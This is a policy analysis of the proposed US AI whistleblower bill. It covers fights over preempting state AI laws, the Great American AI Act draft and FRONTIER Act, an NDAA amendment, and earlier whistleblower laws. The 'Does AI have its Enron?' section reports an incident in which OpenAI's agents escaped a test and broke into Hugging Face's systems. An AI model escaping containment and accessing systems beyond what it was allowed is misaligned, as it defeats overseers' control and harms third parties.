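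Marsha Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who opposed the moratorium from the start, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Less than a day later she backed out. She called the language "unacceptable" because it gave states less room to protect children than her Kids Online Safety Act would, News From The States reported. On the Senate floor she complained that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass technology laws while the states had passed them.

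On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. All seven of the whistleblower bill's current Senate sponsors therefore voted for removal, but so did Cruz, who kept looking for ways to pass preemption. Fewer senators opposed preemption than the vote suggests, because they had little reason to defend the compromise once Blackburn had abandoned it.

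Josh Hawley's opposition was firmer. While the outcome was still in doubt, News From The States named him among the Republicans likely to vote against the moratorium. Many Republicans outside Congress also opposed it, including 17 governors, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

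### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the defence bill for fiscal 2026. Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, circulated preemption language, according to an Axios report that Adams (2025) cites. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led a late push to add it to the bill, Fisher Phillips told its clients.

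Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that on 2 December Scalise conceded the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were still looking at other places. Hawley welcomed the news and called the provision "terrible". He also blamed "big tech and Silicon Valley" for much of the interest in it, The Washington Stand reported.

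Several of the whistleblower bill's supporters had worked against the provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an early endorser of the bill, credited parents, workers, faith leaders and state lawmakers with stopping the provision. More than 290 state lawmakers had written to Congress to oppose it, as had whistleblower groups.

The final defence bill left out preemption and passed the Senate 77 to 20. It included several of Grassley's priorities, among them four law enforcement bills that his Judiciary Committee had approved in May, according to the committee's *Grassley Secures Judiciary Committee Priorities in FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. The committee did not list the AI whistleblower bill among them. Grassley could get bills into the defence package, but unlike those four, the whistleblower bill had not cleared a committee.

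President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. He had already called for "only One Rulebook" on AI, MeriTalk reported. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most onerous laws, and states with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money.

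Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. He left room for other exceptions but did not mention whistleblowers or employment law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections, took effect a few weeks later.

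### The White House's 2026 proposals

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the advisers' recommendations as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework recommends that Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and stop states from regulating AI development at all. States would keep laws that apply to everyone and not just to AI. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. It does not mention whistleblowers, but its recommendations are non-binding, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains, so Congress could add protections for them.

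By then Blackburn had gone from blocking preemption to negotiating the terms on which she would accept it. On 18 March she released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, AI developers' liability and repealing Section 230, which shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what users post.

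In June, Blackburn was leading talks with the White House on a package combining preemption with the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Her spokesperson listed these terms in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). For three years, states would lose the power to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

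The House passed its own children's online safety bill, the KIDS Act, on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. It does not override state AI laws. Ted Lieu voted for it and called it "a good first step", Politico reported. He approved of setting a federal minimum and letting states go further. Obernolte's moratorium, by contrast, would have stopped states from enforcing AI rules even if Congress had set none of its own.

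The whistleblower bill's Republican sponsors are therefore divided on preemption. Hawley opposes it, Obernolte wants it, and Blackburn will accept it in exchange for other laws. The best evidence of Grassley's view is his July 2025 vote, which matched those of 98 other senators.

### What the bill says about state law

The whistleblower bill has no section on state law. It neither overrides state whistleblower laws nor expressly preserves them. The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by contrast, expressly preserves workers' rights under state law.

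Courts would probably let the bill and state laws both apply, because an employer can obey both by not retaliating. In 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a worker at a nuclear fuel plant to sue her employer under state law even though a federal whistleblower law also covered her. The bill's supporters could remove any doubt by copying the Sarbanes-Oxley clause, but that might prompt supporters of preemption to ask for a clause overriding state laws.

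The bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so reporting that a company had broken a state AI law would not by itself qualify for protection. If Congress overrode every state AI law, the bill would still protect the same reports.

In a December 2025 letter, Transparency International U.S. and nine other organisations argued that the bill "only fulfils its potential" if there are meaningful AI laws for companies to break. They are right about what happens after a report. The bill does not limit protected reports to federal agencies, so a worker could report a danger to a state regulator, but a regulator with no law to enforce could do little about it.

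If the bill also covered violations of state AI laws, as Gitau and colleagues propose, the fight over those laws would affect it more. It would protect more reports in states with strong AI laws, but would lose some of that protection if Congress overrode those laws.

### Would preemption remove state whistleblower protections?

California has the most to lose if Congress overrides state AI laws, because SB 53 includes whistleblower protections for AI workers. New York's RAISE Act passed without employee protections, so AI workers there rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

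The House moratorium would probably not have affected general state whistleblower laws. The version in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. A law that prohibits all employers from punishing whistleblowers does not regulate AI models or systems in any ordinary sense.

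The moratorium's exceptions gave these laws less protection than many summaries suggested. Inside Global Tech described three separate exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws, and an analysis for IAPP took a similar view. But the text of 20 May joins the three conditions with "and". Read literally, it exempted only laws that met all three, and no whistleblower law would meet the first, which required that a law's main purpose be to help people deploy or adopt AI. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, blamed its defeat partly on "serious drafting flaws".

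The House text also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. This exception might have helped preserve California's general whistleblower law, because California treats some retaliation as a crime.

SB 53 was still a bill in California's legislature when the House voted, but the moratorium would have applied to laws passed during its ten years as well as existing ones. SB 53's whistleblower rules would have been at greater risk than a general whistleblower law because they apply only to frontier AI developers. California could have argued that the rules regulate how companies treat employees rather than AI models. A developer could have replied that they are part of a law about AI models and depend on its definitions. It is hard to predict which argument a court would have accepted.

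The White House framework raises the same problem. General whistleblower laws should survive as laws of general applicability. However, the framework's examples of such laws are ones that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and it does not mention workers. SB 53's rules could be preempted if Congress treated them as regulation of AI development.

The table shows how each proposal would probably affect the two kinds of state law. The entries are inferences from the texts, since no court has ruled on them.

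| Proposal | SB 53's whistleblower rules | General state whistleblower laws |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | At risk if a court found that they regulate AI | Probably safe |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Same risk, but California could keep enforcing them by giving up federal money | Probably safe |
| Executive order, December 2025 | In force unless a court strikes them down | In force |
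| White House framework, March 2026 | At risk if Congress treats them as regulating AI development | Probably safe |

The whistleblower groups were more pessimistic, and predicted in their December letter that preemption would "strip all these protections away". They made that prediction while the wording of the defence bill provision was still unknown.

Part of their argument holds even if general whistleblower laws survive. Many of those laws protect workers who report that an employer has broken the law. According to the letter, courts in 47 states also protect employees from dismissal for reporting violations of state public policy. If Congress overrode a state's AI laws, workers there might no longer be protected for reporting conduct that only those laws prohibited.

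The federal bill could make up for much of what Californians would lose, since it covers more workers than SB 53. But it would not replace SB 53's anonymous reporting channels, so workers who don't want to give their names would be worse off.

### Has the fight slowed the bill?

Preemption has taken up some of the sponsors' time. Obernolte worked on the moratorium, and Blackburn negotiated over preemption two summers in a row. In May 2025, Lori Trahan argued that a moratorium would give Congress even less reason to write its own AI laws, according to Privacy Daily (2025).

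There is much less evidence that the whistleblower bill would have advanced without the fight over state AI laws. Those who wanted to preempt state laws mostly tried to do so through budget and defence bills that Congress was going to debate anyway. The commerce committees and party leaders handled the bargaining, so Cassidy and Walberg were free to hold a hearing on the whistleblower bill at any time.

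The fight may have helped the bill for a while. The American Prospect wrote in May 2025 that momentum was building for the whistleblower bill as the Senate worked on the budget bill. (The magazine also mentioned monetary incentives for whistleblowers, which the whistleblower bill does not offer.) Josh Gottheimer, Elissa Slotkin and Eugene Vindman joined the sponsors between about August and October, after the Senate had removed the moratorium. The moratorium's defeat may have created an opening, but all three could have signed on for other reasons.

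Another possibility is that leaders are holding back the whistleblower bill so they can trade it for preemption later. Blackburn's talks show that such trades are under discussion. According to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), any serious attempt at preemption would need to include protections for children online. Cantwell objected to tying those protections to "bad AI policy".

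Nobody has documented a similar plan for the whistleblower bill. Blackburn's spokesperson did not include it in the terms of the package. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also leaves it out, though it adds the App Store Accountability Act to the children's safety and NO FAKES bills. If leaders were saving the whistleblower bill as a bargaining chip, they would probably have offered it by now.

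Even a bill in Blackburn's package could advance without waiting for a deal. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the NO FAKES Act, which she introduced with Chris Coons, cleared Grassley's Judiciary Committee by voice vote on 18 June. Axios had reported ten days earlier that she wanted it in the preemption package.

The whistleblower groups still took the possibility of a trade seriously. In their December letter, they wrote that federal AI whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption". They did not mention an offer, so they may have been trying to prevent one. All five whistleblower and anti-fraud groups that had asked Cassidy to prioritise the bill also signed this letter, so anyone who proposed the trade would face opposition from the bill's own supporters.

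### Whistleblower protection as a concession

The fight could also help the bill, because supporters of preemption need something to offer in return. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that the 2025 attempts failed because they came without a meaningful federal standard. If that is right, the next attempt will need some safeguards, and whistleblower protection is one of the easiest to add.

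The bill also fits much of what the White House has asked for. The Labor Department would handle complaints, so Congress would not have to create a new AI rulemaking body, which the White House opposes. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and LawAI has described whistleblower protections the same way. The case for these protections grows stronger if states lose power over AI. Luskin argued in 2025 that whistleblower protections could become more important for holding the industry accountable if there is less regulation.

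Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act includes both preemption and whistleblower protection, which is the clearest evidence that the two could be combined. But Obernolte had supported whistleblower protection for more than a year before releasing the draft, so he may have included it for its own sake.

Whistleblower protection by itself would probably not win many votes for preemption. The governors who fought the moratorium wanted to keep their states' power, and Blackburn wanted to protect children and performers. A law protecting AI workers would do neither. It would matter more to Coons and Brian Schatz, who want Congress to learn about AI risks sooner, although both voted to remove the moratorium.

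The trade could also lead Hawley, the bill's only sponsor on the HELP Committee, to withdraw his support. He opposed preemption both times leaders tried to attach it to a larger bill, and his support for whistleblowers might not outweigh his objection to overriding the states.

The trade became less attractive to California's AI workers once SB 53 took effect, because some of them now have protections that a preemption law might take away. Congress could avoid this by exempting state whistleblower protections from any preemption law.

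## Could the bill pass inside a larger federal AI law?

The Great American AI Act looked like the most natural bill to include the whistleblower protections, since Jay Obernolte leads both bills. The draft that he and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026 included preemption, new duties for AI developers, and a whistleblower section that closely follows H.R. 3460. Seven weeks later, they introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower section.

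### What the draft would do

Four other members backed the 269-page draft, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). They were Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a formal bill.

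Most of the safety rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. They would have to publish a safety report with each new model and would have 15 days to tell the Commerce Department's AI centre about a "critical safety incident", such as someone stealing a model or the company losing control of one.

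Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Federally licensed outside auditors would check each company twice a year. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, auditors would have to refer a violation to the attorney general if it involved an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

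In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They would keep laws that apply to everyone and laws on what happens once a model is in use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this limit on state power is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected. As with the earlier proposals, general state whistleblower laws would probably survive, but the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 would be at risk.

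The preemption, the audits and the developers' other duties would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, but the whistleblower section, section 113, has no expiry date. Workers would therefore have kept their new rights after the states got their powers back. That would have been a better trade than whistleblower groups feared when they warned in 2025 against accepting preemption.

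### How section 113 differs from the bill

Section 113 keeps most of the bill, including the remedies that employers would be most likely to fight. The important differences are in what a worker can report. The last column of the table is a judgement based on what the bill's supporters and employers' lawyers have said about similar wording.

| | The bill (H.R. 3460) | Section 113 | Likely effect on votes |
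|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Same | None |
| Dangers covered | Breaches of federal law, poorly handled "substantial and specific" dangers, and security lapses | Breaches of federal law, plus reports of the kinds that federal employees can make | Could reassure some employers, but worry safety advocates and China hawks |
| Reporting channels | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Same | None |
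| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and no forced arbitration | Same | None |

Section 113 defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. Taken alone, this definition would remove the bill's main purpose, which is to protect people who report dangers that break no law. But the section also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under the law for federal employees, and that law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

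It is unclear how much this cross-reference would help. A company could argue that a law about federal employees can't describe anything its own staff do. A worker could reply that this reading would leave the phrase with no effect, because section 113 is about employers in commerce. Courts usually try to give every phrase some effect, so the worker would probably have the better argument, but few people would want to risk their job on it.

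If the worker's reading is right, section 113 is broader than the bill in some ways. A worker could report a danger without showing that the company had failed to "appropriately respond", which is one of the changes Gitau and colleagues want. The federal employee law also covers gross mismanagement and violations of any law, not just laws about AI. Business groups would probably object to this broader coverage once they noticed it. Congress could avoid that dispute by copying the bill's danger standard into section 113, ideally without the "appropriately respond" requirement.

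Section 113 also leaves out the bill's separate protection for reporting security lapses. That could lose it Republican support, since security is probably the main reason both Republican sponsors back H.R. 3460. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring large frontier developers to make and follow a plan for protecting their models from theft. An engineer at one of those companies could report a breach of the plan as a breach of federal law, but an engineer at a smaller company would have less protection for reporting a security lapse.

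The same logic applies to safety plans in general, and it is the best argument for putting whistleblower protection inside a larger AI law. The standalone bill protects reports of lawbreaking, but few laws deal specifically with AI. Under the draft, a large developer that ignored its own published safety plan would be breaking federal law, so an employee who reported it would be protected. Luskin similarly proposes protecting people who report that a company broke its own safety rules.

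Section 113, like the bill, applies to businesses that only use AI, while most of the duties around it apply only to frontier developers. It therefore covers far more workers than SB 53, although IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft, including its whistleblower protections, as nationalising a model that states already use.

### The version without whistleblowers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with the same four colleagues. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says they developed the bill as part of the Great American AI Act. The rest of that draft does not seem to have been introduced.

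The new bill is tougher on developers in several ways. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. The bill's preemption is narrower than the draft's, covering only state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. However, the summary mentions no expiry date for the preemption.

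None of the nine sections in the summary covers whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the AI safety group Canary Institute, calls the omission odd because the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it.

Whistleblower protection is not one of the three subjects on which the FRONTIER Act would restrict the states, so the ban on retaliation in California's SB 53 would probably survive. The anonymous reporting channels that SB 53 requires are less safe, because a company could argue that they are a form of incident reporting.

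The sponsors have not publicly explained why they dropped section 113. They may have wanted to keep the bill away from Tim Walberg's Education and Workforce Committee, since a whistleblower section might have given that committee a claim to part of it. H.R. 3460 has been stuck there since May 2025. The House sent H.R. 9925 to Energy and Commerce and to Science instead, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). But the sponsors also cut research programmes that the Science Committee could have handled, so they may simply have wanted a shorter bill. They may also have expected H.R. 3460 to carry the whistleblower proposal by itself.

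In a post, the Canary Institute describes restoring the section as a four-line amendment. That is optimistic, since section 113 fills about eight pages and House rules could complicate adding it. An amendment must be germane, meaning closely related to the bill it would change, and one test is whether the same committee would handle both. An opponent could object that protection for workers at every business using AI doesn't belong in a bill about frontier developers. Limiting the section to frontier developers would weaken the objection, and the House can also waive the rule before a floor debate.

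As of early September, LegiScan showed no action on H.R. 9925 after its referral, and no committee vote is known since. The bill also faces obstacles unrelated to whistleblowers. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make its new suspension power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president might not want to give up other options. The bill would also create an under secretary with power to write AI rules, which the White House may see as the kind of new rulemaking body it opposes.

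### Obernolte's two roles

Obernolte can help the larger AI law more than he can help H.R. 3460. He sits on both committees that received the FRONTIER Act but not on Education and Workforce, so he can argue for his own bill at a markup instead of asking Walberg to hold one. He also knows both texts well enough to combine them without much negotiation.

The June draft also widened the proposal's support. None of Obernolte's five partners on the draft was on the last known list of H.R. 3460's sponsors. Franklin and Houchin gave section 113 two Republican backers besides Obernolte, while H.R. 3460 has gained only one Republican backer since its introduction. But the five partners were endorsing a 269-page package and may have cared little about section 113, which takes up eight of those pages.

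The disadvantage is that members who oppose Obernolte on preemption, most obviously Josh Hawley in the Senate, would have to vote against whistleblower protection as well. Obernolte would also decide what to give up in negotiations, and the July bill he introduced with Trahan is some evidence of his priorities. It kept a form of preemption but dropped the June draft's whistleblower section, section 113, so it offers less to members who supported the draft partly for that section.

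If the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 3460 both became law, even as separate bills, workers could use the whistleblower law to report violations of the FRONTIER Act. But if the FRONTIER Act passed first, supporters of preemption would already have much of what they wanted, and whistleblower groups would have less to offer them in exchange for votes for H.R. 3460.

### Who objected to the draft

Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan probably expected this, since Roll Call reported that she had already faced significant criticism over the idea of preemption.

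The unions would normally support stronger rights for workers, yet the whistleblower protection in section 113 was apparently not enough to make them accept preemption. Such protection could still help complete a deal that was already close, but the June draft gives little reason to think it can produce one.

Safety groups disagreed over whether the draft was a good start. One complained to Roll Call that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but said its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Bullock also co-wrote the 2025 analysis explaining why AI workers need whistleblower protection, so his view suggests that even people who want section 113 would not accept the whole draft to get it.

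The July changes dealt with part of this criticism by narrowing the preemption. Peters said that advice from researchers, experts and civil society had improved the bill. Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress". The FRONTIER Act also has some support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praised its use of licensed private auditors, with the Commerce Department stepping in only when a risk is imminent.

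Libertarians who oppose most AI regulation would like either version less, because both require the largest developers to undergo audits. The draft's preemption would also have expired after three years, and companies would have spent much of the first year preparing for the new rules.

No AI company or trade group seems to have publicly objected to section 113 in particular, so dropping it in July probably gained the sponsors little. Companies had more expensive parts of the draft to worry about, such as the audits. This is one advantage of a larger law, because employers who might fight double back pay in a standalone bill could accept it as a minor concession in return for one set of national rules.

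### Other AI packages

Obernolte's other large package, the American Leadership in AI Act, is a better political fit for the whistleblower proposal because it avoids preemption. But it contains little that anyone badly wants, so Congress can put it off for another year as easily as the whistleblower bill.

| Package | Main backers | Overrides state AI laws? | Whistleblower protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
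| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu and Obernolte | No | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft | Obernolte and Trahan | Yes, for three years | Yes, in section 113 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Yes, on three subjects | No |
| Blackburn's package with the White House | Marsha Blackburn | Yes, for three years | Not in the published terms |
| Senate Commerce Democrats' framework | Maria Cantwell | Not known | None known |
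| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Yes, some | None known |

Blackburn is best placed to add whistleblower protection to a Senate package because she sponsors S. 1792 and has been negotiating with the White House. She has not publicly asked for it, which suggests that she ranks it well below children's safety and the NO FAKES Act. Still, it would be a small concession to ask for, and Grassley could ask on her behalf.

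Protection for people who report catastrophic risks would fit Cantwell's October 2026 framework, and she could ask for it in any deal that needs Democratic votes. Anthropic's proposal, which Politico published the same month, has no sponsor in Congress. If a member took it up, that would be a good time to ask Anthropic whether it would accept federal protections like those it endorsed in California.

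### Three laws that protected workers this way

Congress has put whistleblower protections inside larger regulatory laws before, usually after a disaster. Three of these laws are useful comparisons because each protected workers across at least one entire industry.

Congress passed corporate whistleblower protections as part of the **Sarbanes-Oxley Act** of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, had warned its chairman about the company's accounts in August 2001. Days later, a lawyer advising Enron wrote that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. In spring 2002, Patrick Leahy and Grassley developed whistleblower protections in a separate Judiciary Committee bill. That June, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud, and Congress hurried to finish a law on corporate accounting. The Senate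 added Leahy's bill to it by 97 votes to 0 on 10 July, and the president signed the combined law on 30 July.

This is the closest precedent for what the AI bill's supporters want. Grassley had a finished text that a committee had approved, and he and Leahy could attach it to a larger bill when one began advancing through Congress. The AI bill also has a finished text, but no committee has approved it.

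**The Dodd-Frank Act** of 2010 was a response to the financial crisis and to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which an outside analyst, Harry Markopolos, had reported to the SEC for years without success. The law gave whistleblowers a share of SEC penalties, strengthened their protection from retaliation and covered workers in consumer finance. The AI bill's double back pay and its deadlines for lawsuits closely follow Dodd-Frank's.

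The Dodd-Frank Act passed mainly because Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers, with almost 60 seats in the Senate. They still needed a few Republican votes, and they dropped a tax of about $19 billion on large financial firms to win over one Republican, Scott Brown of Massachusetts. Whistleblower protection was a small part of a law that the majority was determined to pass. Neither party has a Senate majority of that size now, and Republican leaders are not as committed to passing any one AI bill.

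**The Food Safety Modernization Act** became law in January 2011 after a series of food poisoning outbreaks. The worst, from salmonella in Peanut Corporation of America products, sickened more than 700 people and killed nine. Kenneth Kendrick, a former assistant manager at one of the company's plants, said he had tried to warn state officials about conditions there. The law protects food workers who report violations, and they too complain first to the Labor Department.

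Supporters won votes by exempting many small farms from some of the new rules. The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 25 on 30 November 2010, during a lame-duck session. It had to vote again in December because the first version included revenue provisions, which the Constitution requires to start in the House. The House approved the final text on 21 December. So Congress can finish a regulatory law with whistleblower protections in the last weeks of a session. But the House had already passed its own version in July 2009, and the HELP Committee, which now holds S. 1792, had approved the Senate bill in November 2009. The FRONTIER Act is far from that stage.

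### Does AI have its Enron?

The nearest equivalent is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident clearly affected the debate. Houchin cited it when introducing the FRONTIER Act that week, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The attack was a poor argument for whistleblower protection, however, because no employee had to expose it. Hugging Face reported it first, and OpenAI published its own account five days later, according to the Canary Institute's post. In the Enron and peanut company cases, Congress could point to insiders who had seen the problem and had too little protection. The OpenAI researchers who complained about exit agreements in 2024 are closer to those examples, but they were warning about harms that might happen,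 and no disaster has yet confirmed their warnings.

The damage was also much smaller than in the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which wiped out savings and jobs across the country, or the food contamination cases, which killed people. Congress would face far more pressure if an AI company hid a known danger from regulators until it hurt many people, especially if the company had fired someone for objecting.

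Some of the conditions for a bargain exist. Developers want one set of national rules, and many Democrats want binding safety duties. The Obernolte and Trahan drafts show that a few members from each party can write both into one text. But party leaders have not agreed on how much power to take from the states, and neither chamber has passed any version of the bargain.

Of the earlier laws, Sarbanes-Oxley passed about eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy, and Dodd-Frank and the food law each passed roughly two years after the events that did most to prompt them. On a similar timetable, a law prompted by the July incident would pass between March 2027 and the middle of 2028. The whistleblower proposal is therefore very unlikely to pass as part of a comprehensive AI law before this Congress ends. Supporters would do better to get section 113, with the bill's danger standard restored,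 into the next draft of the FRONTIER Act before its sponsors settle the text.

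## Could the bill pass as part of the annual defence bill?

Congress has passed a defence bill (the NDAA) every year for more than six decades, while no deadline forces it to pass a larger AI law. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to take advantage of that by proposing the whistleblower protections as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA. As of early December, there is no confirmation that the final bill will include their language, and no sign that either chamber has voted to add it.

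The NDAA sets military policy and authorises spending, while a separate law provides the money. Members of Congress find the NDAA hard to vote against because it covers matters such as military pay. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the companion spending bill, cites the Senate's NDAA as the source of a 3.6 percent pay raise for all service members.

### Amendment 6115

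Grassley filed Senate amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's version of the NDAA, for himself and Coons, according to the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June. The Record's list of amendments does not give their subjects, but the sponsors and date fit the June proposal that Sayidali and colleagues called "nearly identical" to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means only that it is on file and a senator can call it up later. Nobody has to vote on it, and most amendments filed this way never get a vote. The order is different from a successful motion to table, which kills an amendment.

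Grassley and Coons's amendment was one of 541 that senators filed to the defence bill that day, and senators filed another 108 on 13 July. Many had little to do with defence. One would have changed drinking water law, and another would have barred federal agencies from regulating the practice of medicine. The whistleblower amendment's subject therefore didn't prevent Grassley and Coons from filing it, but the filing didn't show that it had much support.

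Grassley's name was on at least ten of the amendments filed on 24 June, and Coons's on at least fifteen. If negotiators offered either senator only a few of his requests, he would have to decide whether to prioritise this one. None of the bill's five other Senate sponsors joined Grassley and Coons on amendment 6115, although all five put their names to other amendments that day. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, filed one with twenty cosponsors, including Coons, Hawley, Schatz and Slotkin. Senators can support an amendment without cosponsoring it, but Grassley and Coons do not seem to have organised a similar campaign for theirs.

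Sayidali and colleagues say the NDAA version strengthens the protections by covering contractors as well as employees. That seems wrong as a comparison with the bill, which already covers current and former independent contractors. They may have been comparing the NDAA version with California's SB 53, which they discuss just before.

The amendment may also cover some people the bill might miss. The bill's text, as published by U.S. Congress, defines an employer as someone who pays a worker in exchange for work. An AI company might argue that it did not employ an engineer whom a staffing firm paid to work in the AI company's offices. An amendment that covered contractors' own staff would settle that question.

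### Where the defence bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA, H.R. 8800, on 4 June. In *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), Roll Call reported "politically charged debates" in the committee about the Iran war and other issues, and expected the House to take up the NDAA by its July recess. The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links to a tracker of floor amendments and a stream of the House debate, so the NDAA probably reached the floor. The page doesn't give a final vote result or link to a text agreed with the Senate, though it may be out of date.

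The Senate was still working on its version in mid-July, when senators filed the last 108 of those amendments. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, so negotiators had many other disputes to work through before reaching AI whistleblowers. In an undated post, the watchdog group POGO called the bill "almost done". In November, banks and utilities were still asking Congress to add the extension of the cyber information-sharing law, which suggests they thought the text could still change.

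In 2025, negotiators published the final defence bill on 7 December and the president signed it on 18 December. If this year's schedule is similar, supporters of the whistleblower amendment have very little time left to add it. Once leaders publish an agreed text, they usually bring it to the floor under procedures that block amendments.

### How an unrelated proposal gets in

A senator can get an amendment into the Senate's version in two ways. One is a separate floor vote, but leaders allow few of these because the bill takes up so much floor time. The other is a managers' package, a set of uncontroversial amendments that the bill's managers assemble and the Senate adopts together. The managers are normally the leaders of the Armed Services Committee, currently its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed of Rhode Island.

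The Senate usually adopts a managers' package by unanimous consent, so any senator can keep an amendment out of it by objecting. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The whistleblower amendment would restrict AI companies less than most safety bills would, but a senator who opposes new AI rules in general might still object to it.

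In the House, the Armed Services Committee can add a proposal when it marks up the defence bill. After that, a member has to ask the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House will debate. Sayidali and colleagues mention only a Senate amendment, and no House version is known. Eugene Vindman, who cosponsors H.R. 3460 and sits on House Armed Services, would have been an obvious person to offer one, but the committee finished its markup almost three weeks before Grassley and Coons filed the Senate amendment.

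The leaders of the two Armed Services Committees, known as the "Big Four", then direct negotiations to combine the two chambers' versions into one. They are Wicker, Reed, House chairman Mike Rogers of Alabama and Adam Smith of Washington, the senior House Democrat on defence. In recent years they have usually negotiated privately instead of convening a formal conference committee. This gives them more freedom to include a provision that neither chamber has passed, so amendment 6115 could still be included without a vote of its own.

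Before including a provision that belongs to other committees, the Big Four by custom ask for clearance from the chair and senior minority member of each committee with jurisdiction, in both chambers. For the whistleblower language, those would be Bill Cassidy and Bernie Sanders of the Senate labour committee, and Tim Walberg and Bobby Scott of the House labour committee. An objection from any of these committee leaders would usually keep it out.

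| Step | Who decides | What is known about the whistleblower language |
|---|---|---|
| File an amendment in the Senate | Any senator | Grassley and Coons filed it on 24 June |
| Add it to the Senate version | Wicker and Reed, if no senator objects; otherwise a floor vote | No vote known |
| Add it to the House version | House Armed Services, or the Rules Committee and then the House | No House amendment known |
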